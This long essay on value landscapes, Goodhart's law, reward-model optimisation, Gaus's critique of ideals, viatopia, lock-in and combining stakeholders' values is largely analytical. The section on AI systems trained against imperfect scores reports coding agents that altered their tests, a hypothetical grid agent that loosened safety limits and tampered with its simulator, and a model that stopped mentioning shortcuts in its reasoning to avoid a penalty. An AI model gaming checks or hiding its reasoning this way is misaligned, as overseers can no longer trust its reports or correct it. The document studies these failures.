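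He proved that this happens exactly when the height of the highest peak varies far less between random landscapes than the height of a single point does. If v is the variance of the highest peak's height, the average covariance between the values at the old and new peaks is at most v/(1 − ρ).

On a House-of-Cards landscape, different futures have independent values, so this formula limits the chance that the peak stays where it was. With 1,000 features and ρ = 0.99, that chance is at most about 12%. If the peak moves, it is equally likely to land on any other future, so the new peak differs from the old one on about 500 features. If the features instead do not interact and each has its own normally distributed weight, optimising a proxy with the same ρ sets only about 45 of them wrongly. Yet in both cases, optimising the proxy achieves 99% of the best possible gain on average.

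Optimising a slightly wrong value function loses little value, because a future that becomes the best after a small change to the function must already have been close to the best before it. Chatterjee uses this argument to show that many chaotic landscapes have several near-best states with little in common.

In later work on spin glasses, Chatterjee replaced a random fraction of the weights between features. He then compared a state from the original landscape with one from the altered one, both picked at random with high-value states more likely to be chosen. As the number of features grows, the two states become almost unrelated, even if the replaced fraction shrinks to zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. The proof does not cover the exact best state. Some of these results also apply only to enormous systems, and Chatterjee notes that one earlier bound has no practical significance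 even for a system with as many parts as Avogadro's number.

If value behaves like this, two people with almost the same values could have ideal futures that differ in nearly every respect, yet each could think the other's was almost perfect. So if someone else's utopia seemed strange to us, that would be weak evidence that we would lose much by living in it.

### Errors with heavy tails

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Random landscapes with normally distributed errors show only a mild form of this problem, because a better proxy score still means a better future on average, but that result changes if a few errors are enormous.

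Suppose that 20 features give about a million futures, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 100. A faulty proxy adds a bonus to one future in 10,000, or about 105 of them. If every bonus is 1,000 points, optimising the proxy selects the best of those 105 futures, which is worth about 99 on average. But if the bonuses range from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the future with the largest bonus is almost always selected, and it is worth 50 on average, the same as a random future. Large errors therefore cause failure only if they vary so much that differences in true value no longer affect which future is selected.

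*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses what happens as we keep a smaller and smaller fraction of options, those with the highest proxy scores, when the proxy's errors are independent of the true goal. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected options approaches zero, but extremely slowly, and the options keep getting better on the true goal. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, so that huge errors are not very rare, stricter selection first makes the options better on the true goal and then makes them worse, until they are no better than random ones.

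El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such errors, even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

A few months earlier, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had studied the same problem in language model training. Developers often train a model to score highly on a reward model, a second network trained to predict human ratings. They usually penalise the model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and almost no divergence from the original model, but are no more useful than it.

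Suppose the original model's output has a one in 10^12 chance of scoring above a million because of a fault in the reward model. Raising that chance to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 points to the average score. It leaves 99.99% of outputs as they were, and the divergence from the original model is only about 0.002. Errors this large are much rarer when the tails are light, so raising their chance to one in 10,000 would require a far larger divergence. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

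That guarantee requires the errors to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a case where true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is exactly right about every option more than one unit from average. For options closer to average, the proxy has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true value, and none has a heavy tail. But almost every extremely high score now comes from a near-average option with a large positive error, so selecting for such scores can't raise the true value above 1.

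El-Mhamdi and Hoang found an even worse case, in which the errors again average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal. If the errors' tails are heaviest for the worst options, increasing selection makes the outcome worse without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the proxy still raises the goal, whether or not they are correlated. They call this case benign. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. In that example, lighter tails make the goal fall faster, so how bad the outcome is depends on which futures have the large errors as well as on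 how heavy the tails are.

### Features missing from the proxy

Some errors have a systematic cause, such as leaving out something we value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with several attributes, all of which people want more of. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy value function includes only some of them. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the optimiser could otherwise take resources from it to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards.

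Their main example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. The proxy rewards only revenue and quality. As these rise together and the other two fall, total value increases until all four attributes are at 5 and the total is 20. Further optimisation lowers it. If attributes can't fall below zero, revenue and quality end at about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

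This outcome is bad but not catastrophic, because the minimum value is zero, which is not very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved an exact condition for unlimited losses. The condition is that, for any level of value, the combinations of attributes that resources allow and that reach this level all lie within finite limits. No amount of one attribute can then make up for an unlimited fall in another, so optimising any incomplete proxy will push value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

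The loss from omitting an attribute depends as much on how attributes combine as on how far the omitted one can fall. If value is a sum of 20 equal parts and the proxy omits one, we lose at most 5% of the total, but if value is a product and the omitted factor falls to zero, we lose everything. Yudkowsky's examples of missing boredom or missing consciousness are therefore most convincing if value is a product. They also depend on something making the omitted factor fall, such as competition for resources, because an optimiser has no reason to change a factor that nothing else depends on.

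Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by updating the proxy as conditions change. In the recommendation example, adding diversity and well-being to the proxy when the total reached 20 would have prevented the decline.

### How much a safe proxy must specify

In the random-landscape calculation, optimising a useless proxy leads to an average possible future, which could be far worse than today's world. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build their argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* on this difference between an average future and the present. They compare an agent that acts at random with a very capable agent that optimises a random goal. A robot with random controls will probably fall over and do little harm, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

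They then calculate how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold. In a simplified case, the minimum is roughly:

bits needed ≈ threshold × rarity of safe outcomes in bits ÷ attainability

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome. If it is low, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because most will be impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data and that a proxy might need millions or billions of alternatives, which would make a safe proxy impractical.

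Other assumptions give a much smaller number. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rarity of 40 bits and an attainability of one in a million, the full formula gives about 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes. That is only a minimum, but developers routinely train AI systems on far more data, so the argument depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

The result of optimising a proxy also depends on how well the proxy generalises. The main theorem assumes that outcomes' values are independent, as on a House-of-Cards landscape, so learning about one outcome gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal value. They argue that grouping hardly helps if a group's members are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if attainability varied independently within a group, large groups would help,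 because a group of 10 million outcomes, each with a one in a million chance of being attainable, would almost certainly contain one that was.

The same paper proves that a weak proxy can still be useful to an agent with limited capabilities. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting at random, as long as the random actions are not all equally good. A capable agent that optimised the same proxy without limits could cause a catastrophe. The recommendation system follows this pattern, since its value rises before it falls.

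### AI systems trained against imperfect scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores given by two openly available reward models, both much smaller than today's leading AI models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for text that one of the reward models would score highly, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own replies. The chat model had about a one in 10^582 chance of writing that text. Making it do so 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average score, while causing a large divergence from the original chat model.

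This is evidence against failure caused by heavy-tailed errors, at least for those reward models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. It does not rule out errors that depend on true value. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) had earlier found that optimising too hard against small reward models made true performance worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in that study probably depended on true value, because light-tailed, independent errors should not have this effect.

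Omitted features are a more obvious problem in recent AI systems. Marklund and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work. The score measured how many tests passed, but not whether the tests still checked anything. In their hypothetical example, an agent that manages an electricity grid reduces recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator meant to detect the danger. Developers can add a rule against each trick they discover, but they can't list every trick in advance.

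Better knowledge of human concepts would help with some of these errors. Grace's comparison with faces suggests that a system trained on many examples could learn what we value about as well as image models learn what a face looks like. Kwa and colleagues' search of a reward model gives this idea mixed support. They found no text with an enormous score, but the highest-scoring text outscored an average reply even though it was about as improbable, per word fragment, as random characters from the model's vocabulary. The reward model had learned enough to rank ordinary replies usefully, but its scores were unreliable on text unlike anything people write.

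A system can also have the right concept and still learn the wrong behaviour, if the score does not reward using the concept. Suppose developers mean to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but instead penalise it for mentioning them in its written reasoning. A model that recognises every shortcut could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them, without taking any fewer.

This case illustrates omission more than heavy tails, because the penalty applied to what the model wrote about shortcuts but not to shortcuts it took silently. The model had described its shortcuts in earlier reasoning, so a failure to recognise them probably doesn't explain the change. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning alone would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

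## Local improvement or pursuit of an ideal

Judgements about ideal societies may be especially unreliable because nobody has lived in one, just as a reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike anything people write. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus argued that this unreliability makes an ideal society a poor guide to reform.

*The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) describes the dispute that Gaus joined. The economist Amartya Sen had argued that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing anything about the highest mountain. He thought reformers could likewise compare the societies open to them without a theory of perfect justice. The philosopher John Simmons replied that a society that only ever moves uphill may get stuck on a lower peak, so it needs to know where the highest one is.

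### A sure gain or a distant ideal

According to Gaus, who is right depends on how rugged the landscape is. If it has one peak, Sen is right, because every improvement leads towards the best society. If similar societies differ greatly in value, an ideal helps only people who can precisely judge every society on the way to it. An ideal is most useful between these extremes, where successive improvements can lead to the wrong peak but similar societies are still close in value. Even there, Gaus thought, we can predict only how societies close to our own would work. We therefore often face what he called "The Choice", between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an uncertain ideal in another direction.

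In a reply to his critics, Gaus illustrates the problem with a model by Scott Page, a social scientist who studies complex systems. In the model, a society makes decisions in several areas, and in each area it uses a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D). Gaus's version has four areas: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, in that order. This gives 81 possible societies, and he assigns values to four of them.

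| Society | Value | Differences from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| BMMM (the present) | 50 | 3 |
| BMBM | 60 | 3 |
| DMMM | 40 | 2 |
| DMDD (the ideal) | 100 | 0 |

Letting people vote on public goods would bring the society closer to its ideal. But if the market still sets incomes, the rich may control the vote, so DMMM is worth only 40. A bureaucracy in charge of incomes gives experts more power than a democratic socialist would like, but it may distribute money more fairly, so BMBM is worth 60.

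Gaus describes BMBM as a step away from the ideal. If we count differences, however, BMBM is exactly as far from the ideal as the present society is, so the society could gain 10 points without moving further from the ideal. Gaus gets a different answer because, in his model, which societies resemble each other depends on the theory of justice. He notes that someone who ordered the same societies differently would not face The Choice.

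Gaus's doubts about the value of the ideal don't depend on the order. DMBM lies between the present and the ideal, DMDD. If we know too little about DMBM to say what it is worth, we can hardly be sure what DMDD is worth. Gaus expects that a society that reached DMBM would drastically revise its ideal.

Page's own example has ten areas, and so 3^10 = 59,049 possible societies. The ideal, MMMBBBDDDD, is worth 100. A society that differs from it in two areas is worth 80, while one that differs in eight is worth 90. This could happen even if the areas didn't interact, because some departures from the ideal may lower a society's value more than others. A market in the ninth area might lower it by 18 points, while every other departure lowers it by one or two. Correcting any departure would then raise the society's value, and local improvements would lead straight to the ideal. The Choice arises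 only if adopting one of the ideal's institutions can make a society worse, as it does at DMMM.

### Why one institution's value depends on the others

Page suggests several ways this can happen. Suppose a university would do best if teachers voted on who teaches each class, a market set salaries and fixed rules governed registration. A market already sets salaries, but administrators assign the teachers and students bid for places in classes. Administrators can see from the bids which teachers students want, so they may assign teachers better than a vote would. Without the bids, they would know little about what students want, and a vote would be better. The university might therefore lose by switching only to voting or only to fixed rules, although it would gain by doing both.

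Habits can also spread from one institution to another. People who deal mostly in markets may become good at pursuing their own interests, and that skill can do harm in a bureaucracy. A society that used only markets could then be a peak, and so could one that used only bureaucracies or only votes. In a federation, each level of government may work well partly because the others stop it from overreaching.

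In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, Barrett (2020) gives the example that opening the borders might improve a society, and so might generous welfare programmes, but doing both could strain the programmes until they fail. The theory of the second best, a more general result from economics, holds that if a market cannot meet all the conditions for an efficient outcome, meeting more of them does not necessarily make things better.

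Barrett adds that one reform can affect whether the next is possible. If immigration reduces public support for welfare, a country that opens its borders first may be unable to expand welfare later. A reform can also create a group with the power to defend it, or provoke a backlash. The landscape model leaves out these effects if it describes a society only by its institutions. We could add public support as a feature, but reformers could not change it as directly as they can change a law.

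Gaus cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom as evidence that institutions interact. They found that the effect of one rule depends strongly on other rules and on local conditions. This supports his first premise but does not establish that societies have many peaks, because features can depend on each other without blocking any route upwards.

### How far a society has to look

Page measures the difficulty of a landscape by its step size, the number of choices a society must be able to change at once to escape every peak except the best. A landscape with only one peak has a step size of one. The example with three reforms has a step size of two, because a society at 000 can adopt inspections and a joint force at once and then disarm.

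Page's model has 20 areas of decision with three possible institutions in each, which gives about 3.5 billion possible societies. Each area has two alternatives to its present institution. There are 190 ways to choose two areas to change, leading to 760 different societies, and 4,845 ways to choose four, leading to 77,520.

A more rugged landscape may require longer leaps, and it also makes their results harder to predict. In the NK model with 20 features, the value of a future four changes away has a correlation of 0.63 with the value of the present if K = 1, 0.28 if K = 4 and 0.04 if K = 9. The more we need to look at distant societies, the less we can learn about them from our own. Page argues that Gaus offers no escape from this dilemma.

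Knowing which features interact would help. Suppose a society has 20 features with two settings each, divided into four groups of five, and features interact only within their group. Leaving a low peak may take up to five simultaneous changes, and there are 21,699 ways to change between one and five features. But a society that knows the groups can improve each one separately. Each group has only 31 alternatives to its present settings, so there are 124 combinations to check.

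### Whether different perspectives remove false peaks

Page and the economist Lu Hong proposed that people can also escape low peaks by searching with others who see the problem differently. Each person has a perspective, a way of describing the options that determines which ones seem close together. The group gets stuck only when no member can find a better option nearby.

In the example with three reforms, 000 is no longer a peak if inspections and a joint force count as one step. A group therefore gets stuck only at 111 if one member treats those two reforms as one step and another considers each reform separately.

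Hong and Page concluded that a sufficiently diverse group gets stuck only at the best option. This depends heavily on the definition of "sufficiently diverse", which requires that for every lesser option, at least one member sees something better nearby. The members must also agree on what counts as better and recognise an improvement when somebody proposes it.

Gaus doubted that they could recognise it. A change that is small in one person's description may be enormous in another's, so most of the group will struggle to judge it. A more diverse group has more options to consider, but each member will find a larger share of them strange. People with very different perspectives may also dismiss each other's ideas as nonsense. Gaus's example is a radical atheist and an evangelical Christian who will not listen to each other. They might still learn from each other indirectly if the evangelical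 talks to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist.

Page considered several replies. Engineers can test a distant option, such as a new wing shape, and learn its value directly, but nobody can do this for a whole society. A large group might instead vote on which of two societies is better. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This falls to about 16% if people tend to misjudge the unfamiliar society, so that each has only a 45% chance of being right.

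Averaging rough estimates is another possibility. For any set of estimates,

(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the estimates

If the members of two groups make equally large errors, the group whose members disagree more has the more accurate average. Averaging does little to correct mistakes that everyone shares, which are likely if nobody has seen a society of the kind in question. Page suggested giving more weight to people for whom the proposal is a small change.

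Page also pointed out that distant options are not always hard to judge. A film crew that has tentatively chosen Boston might consider Boulder because the names are close alphabetically. Boulder is far from Boston, but the crew can still find out what filming there would be like. However, Page conceded that reorganising a society is more like rewriting large parts of a genome than like choosing a city, and that none of these replies overcomes Gaus's objection.

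### Whether Gaus has an ideal of his own

Wiens instead objects that the landscape model starts with a value for every society and does not explain where the values come from. He prefers a model without distances, made up of a set of possible societies, assumptions about how the world works that narrow the set, and criteria for comparing any two societies that remain. The ideal is whichever of these does at least as well as all the others.

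Wiens argues that Gaus has an ideal too by this standard. Gaus recommends an "Open Society" in which people may do whatever no rule prohibits, rights give each person a protected sphere, and markets allow exchange. He defends it by comparing it with alternatives and arguing that it copes better with deep disagreement. Wiens replies that this makes the Open Society at best the highest peak in the region that Gaus's assumptions pick out. Gaus would still have to show that we can get there from where we are, and that the move is worth the sacrifices it would require.

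Gaus answered that a ranking alone is of little use to people who have to start from where they are. He compared them to a manufacturer that wants a better product but doesn't yet have designs for most of the possible versions. A sensible manufacturer puts most of its research teams on small improvements and a few on radical ideas whose prospects nobody can estimate. Gaus also thought that pairwise comparison makes ideals too easy to find, because even a poor list of options may have a best one, and too hard, because proving that a society is the best possible would require a complete list.

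The landscape model is more useful for deciding what to try next than for defending a final goal. Gaus recommends the Open Society as a way of searching and also claims that it is better than the alternatives, so it needs to be defended both as a search method and as a goal.

### Aiming for a good position

A goal can also lie between the next improvement and the ideal. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, doubts that such goals are useful. A society that is too good to reach from here, but not good enough to teach us about perfection, seems to serve neither as a plan nor as an ideal. Holbo was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who described a "realistic utopia".

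In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes an intermediate goal he calls viatopia, a society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed final state, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one by one. He argues that past utopias look terrible to later generations, so we should expect ours to as well. He also argues that protopianism gives us no way to decide which problems to solve first if superintelligent AI brings many at once.

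MacAskill's provisional list of the features of a viatopia includes material abundance, very low risks of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It also includes people willing to reflect on their values, and institutions that keep many futures possible. He compares aiming for viatopia to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see where they are.

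The comparison with higher ground can mislead us, since height on a landscape of futures represents value, not how far one can see. In the example with three reforms, a society at 000 is worth 60 but cannot reach 111 through single improvements. A society at 110 is worth only 55, but its next improvement always takes it to 111. The society at 110 is better by MacAskill's definition, although someone who judged societies by their present value would choose 000.

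But to know that 110 is the better position, we need to know that 111 is valuable. Gaus's objection to distant ideals therefore also applies to viatopia, though less strongly, because wealth and peace would help with many different goals. The objection is strongest against claims that a particular society is on track for a near-best future.

One reader of Moorhouse and MacAskill's series objected to their picture of the future as a voyage to an island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through unknown waters, some better than others. On this view, we should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions, even if it never finds the island. Moorhouse accepted that the island picture has flaws, since good futures may not form one small region and the journey itself has value. He also acknowledged that maximising the chance of a great future could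 do harm, for example if it meant giving someone complete power and hoping they use it well.

Barrett's proposal resembles the reader's. He wants institutions to become "better at getting better" by trying many solutions, keeping the successful ones and learning from failures. This doesn't require identifying an ideal, but it works only if a society can tell which solutions succeed.

Some evidence supports trying many options even if each test is rough. Nadel and Pritchett (2015), in *Learning about Program Design With Rugged Fitness Spaces*, simulated social programmes whose results change sharply with small changes in design. Testing many designs, even with small samples, led to better programmes than learning through randomised controlled trials. The simulation assumed a rugged landscape, and it modelled programmes rather than whole societies.

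Experiments can also change what people want. Barrett and Buchanan (2023) argue in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World* that experiments reduce uncertainty about both which goals are worth pursuing and how to achieve them. But an experiment may produce nothing relevant, and people may avoid the most informative experiments or ignore their results.

### What advanced AI would change

Advanced AI could let a society judge more of the landscape. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that it will model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead. A computer can easily estimate how good each of 77,520 societies would be, but the highest estimate will tend to be too high.

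Suppose the societies have independent, normally distributed values. If a forecaster's estimates for the 760 societies two changes away have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the society with the highest estimate is on average 2.8 standard deviations better than a typical society. If the correlation falls to 0.5 for the 77,520 societies four changes away, the society with the highest estimate is only 2.2 standard deviations better, despite there being about a hundred times as many options. Searching four changes away gives a better result only if the correlation there is above about 0.66.

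AI systems might help more by identifying which institutions interact, since this can reduce thousands of combinations to a few hundred. *How to make the future better*, a summary of Forethought's proposals, also recommends using AI for advice, strategy research and coordination, so that people make the most important decisions as wisely as possible.

AI may also speed up the climb. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even if developers stop increasing the computing power they use. A faster climb does not by itself change which peak a society reaches, but it leaves less time to notice a mistake before the next decision, unless people and institutions also learn faster.

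AI systems could increase or reduce diversity. They could explain unfamiliar proposals to people who would otherwise dismiss them, which would answer part of Gaus's objection. But if a million people take advice from the same model, they may all make the same mistake. If advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their advice can remove at most half of the error variance, however many advisers there are.

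Concentrated power could narrow the search further. Forethought notes that a dictator would not have to justify their moral views to anyone and might never hear an opposing argument. People may also be able to design AI systems, and perhaps their own descendants, to share their present values. Later generations would then be less likely to discover any errors in those values.

### Choices that a society cannot undo

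The largest change may be that some choices become permanent. A dominant government could build an AI system whose goal was to enforce a particular constitution, and put it in charge of the military and the police. The government could keep copies of the original system to check that later versions still had that goal. According to Forethought, such a constitution could last indefinitely. Digital minds that do not die, or easily defended settlements around other stars, could also preserve an early distribution of power.

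Forethought adopts a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature is locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature may still change. On a landscape, lock-in means that a society can reach far fewer peaks than before. This may be good, as it is at 110, where the only peak still within reach is the best one.

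MacAskill thinks that lock-in can begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. A government might secure its power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His own judgement is that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that nobody knows what the world will look like after a technological explosion, so we should doubt that we can predict our effects on it.

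Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests giving new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

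Expiry dates partly answer another objection in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, that a treaty on space signed today could prevent a better one that superintelligent AI would help us write. But they are only as reliable as the people who decide on renewal, and a government approaching escape velocity could renew its own powers every time.

Keeping options open can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Forethought would like to slow the fastest period of AI progress, and one way is to give a single country or project a large enough lead that it can pause without being overtaken. The same lead could let whoever controls the project rule everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers versions of this approach in which several companies or allied democracies share the power.

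### When the landscape moves

In the model so far, the value of each future is fixed, but new technology, population growth and climate change can alter which institutions work best. Page calls a landscape that changes in this way a dancing landscape. He thinks these changes make an ideal even less relevant, because today's ideal may later become a low point on the landscape.

How much this matters depends on how fast the landscape changes compared with the society. Suppose there are 20 features, each right setting is worth 5 points, and each feature has a 10% chance every year that its right setting switches. Two societies start with 10 features right and can change one feature a year. The first always corrects a feature that is currently wrong, and in the long run it stays at about 75 points. The second works towards what was ideal at the start. It gets there after ten years, but by then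 it has only about 11 features right and scores about 55 points, little more than a random future.

If each feature has only a 1% chance of switching, the second society reaches a future worth about 91. The old plan then does much less harm, though following current information is still better.

This example has a single peak at any time, which favours climbing. On a rugged landscape, a society that climbs may still get stuck, although the landscape's movement sometimes frees it by lowering its peak or raising a neighbouring point. Page thinks the world is becoming more interdependent, so that the landscape gains peaks as it moves. A society would then need to consider larger changes with less time to study them.

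Forethought expects some of this movement to stop eventually, because new inventions will rarely surprise a civilisation that has discovered nearly every possible technology. A distant ideal could then become a better guide, but a society that had already locked in its institutions might be unable to follow it.

### Climbing, aiming and waiting

We can compare the policies with a purely illustrative calculation that extends Gaus's example. Suppose a society worth 50 is about to make a permanent choice. If it climbs, it will be worth 60. Aiming for its ideal will make it worth 100 if the ideal works as hoped and 40 if it does not.

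The society could also study the ideal before choosing. If it learns whether the ideal works, it chooses accordingly, and if it learns nothing, it takes whichever option has the higher expected value. But while it waits, someone may impose a permanent arrangement worth 40. We assume the future is so long that the value lost during the wait doesn't matter.

| Chance that the ideal works | Chance that study settles the question | Risk of a bad lock-in while waiting | Climb | Aim | Keep options open |
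|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | **60** | 52 | 59 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 60 | 52 | **62** |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 60 | 70 | **74** |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 60 | **70** | 67 |
| 90% | 50% | 20% | 60 | **94** | 84 |

Climbing through local improvements works best when the ideal is doubtful and study is unlikely to help, which is roughly how Gaus saw our situation. Waiting to study the options works best when study is informative and the society can protect itself in the meantime. Aiming for the ideal works best when the society already has good reason to trust it, or when waiting is too dangerous.

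The results change if the society can try its ideal and, if that fails, still move to the society worth 60. Aiming for the ideal is then worth 68 even if it has only a 20% chance of working, which is better than either alternative in the first two rows, and trying the ideal becomes a way of studying it. This is a strong reason for both ambitious and cautious reformers to keep choices reversible.

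They also depend on how bad failure could be. If a failed ideal were worth −200, an 80% chance of success would give an expected value of only 40, and the society should take the sure 60. An ideal that requires handing someone unlimited power could easily fail this badly.

A society can follow different policies for different decisions. It can test school reforms in one town and reverse them easily, but it may get only one chance to allocate the resources of other star systems. Charbel Raphael proposes combining small local experiments, a budget for urgent problems and viatopia as a shared direction. He thinks the shared direction is the hard part because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design.

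## Aggregating the values of several stakeholders

Two people can agree about every fact and still want different futures. We represent this on a landscape by giving each person their own values over the same futures, while keeping the same rule about which futures are neighbours. A change that takes one person uphill may then take the other downhill.

### Two people and eight futures

Suppose the values in the example with three reforms belong to one person, A, and that a second person, B, thinks disarmament is excellent on its own but dislikes inspectors and joint forces.

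| Future | Value to A | Value to B | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 3,600 | **60** |
| 001 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 1,500 | 30 |
| 010 | 45 | 40 | 85 | 1,800 | 40 |
| 011 | 65 | 20 | 85 | 1,300 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | **140** | **4,000** | 40 |
| 101 | 45 | 55 | 100 | 2,475 | 45 |
| 110 | 55 | 70 | 125 | 3,850 | 55 |
| 111 | 100 | 35 | 135 | 3,500 | 35 |

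A future is in the Pareto set if no other future is better for one person and at least as good for the other. Here the set contains 000, 100, 110 and 111. Both people prefer 000 to 001, 010 and 101, and both prefer 111 to 011, so they can rule out half the futures while still disagreeing about the rest.

They need some rule to choose among the other four. Choosing the highest sum or the highest product gives 100, which is B's favourite and A's least favourite of all eight. If the aim is to help whoever does worse, the choice is 000, where each gets 60.

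Each rule needs information that the two people's rankings don't contain. Doubling all of A's values would leave A's ranking unchanged but move the highest sum to 111. The location of the highest product doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on what counts as zero. Lowering all of A's values by 30 points would move the highest product to 111 as well. Helping the worse-off person requires knowing both the units and the zero, since we have to judge who is worse off.

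The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the highest product of each person's gains over what they would get without a deal. If A and B would otherwise stay at 000, no other future is better for both, so they stay there. If they would otherwise be at 101, Nash's rule gives 110, and if at 011, it gives 111. Forethought points out that the outcome of bargaining depends on the parties' relative power and on what happens if they fail to agree, and that both can change over time.

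Combining values also changes the peaks. B's landscape has one peak, 100, and A's has two, 000 and 111. Their sum has peaks at 100 and 111. With B's values added, the society is no longer stuck at 000, because disarming now raises the sum by 20 points, although A loses 20.

In the NK model, the sum of many people's values is no smoother than any one person's. If everyone's values have the same K and the same interacting features, the sum is itself an NK landscape with that K. The sum can even have several peaks when each person's landscape has only one. Suppose there are 20 features, A wants all zeros and B wants all ones, and each person's value halves with every feature that differs from their ideal. Each person's landscape peaks only at their own ideal, but the sum peaks at both.

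### Blending and dividing

So far A and B have had to live in the same future. If they can divide the world's resources instead, they could use 55% to build 100 and 45% to build 111. The value to each person is then:

A: 0.55 × 40 + 0.45 × 100 = 67

B: 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 35 = 70.75

Both people do better than at 110 (55 and 70) and better than at 000 (60 each). This holds for any share for 100 between 54% and 66%. So both futures that look like compromises are worse than giving each person's favourite future part of the world.

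A weighted sum never selects these compromises. If A's values get less than 52% of the weight, the weighted sum is highest at 100, and if they get more, it is highest at 111. Researchers call a Pareto option "supported" if some set of weights selects it. When an option is unsupported, some division among other options is at least as good for everyone.

Dividing also compares well with fighting. If A and B each have an even chance of winning control and imposing their favourite future, A can expect 70 and B 67.5, before subtracting whatever the fight destroys. Even if the fight destroyed a tenth of all value, both would expect more than the 60 they get at 000. An equal division also gives them 70 and 67.5, but with nothing lost to fighting. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, that agents with different values may expect to do better by compromising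 than by continuing to fight for everything.

The calculation relies on three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **Resources are divisible.** Star systems may be, but a climate is not, and disarmament in 55% of the world might leave that part defenceless against the rest. A and B could draw lots for the whole world, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.
- **Value is proportional to the share of resources.** Some goods need a minimum size. If a future's value fell with the square of its share, the same division would give A about 32 and B about 37, and both would prefer 000.
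- **Neither person objects to what the other does.** A gets 40 points per unit from B's part of the world in this example. If A thought 100 was an atrocity worth −100, the division would be worth −10 to A. Someone who believes that wild animals mostly suffer can't ignore a neighbour's nature reserve.

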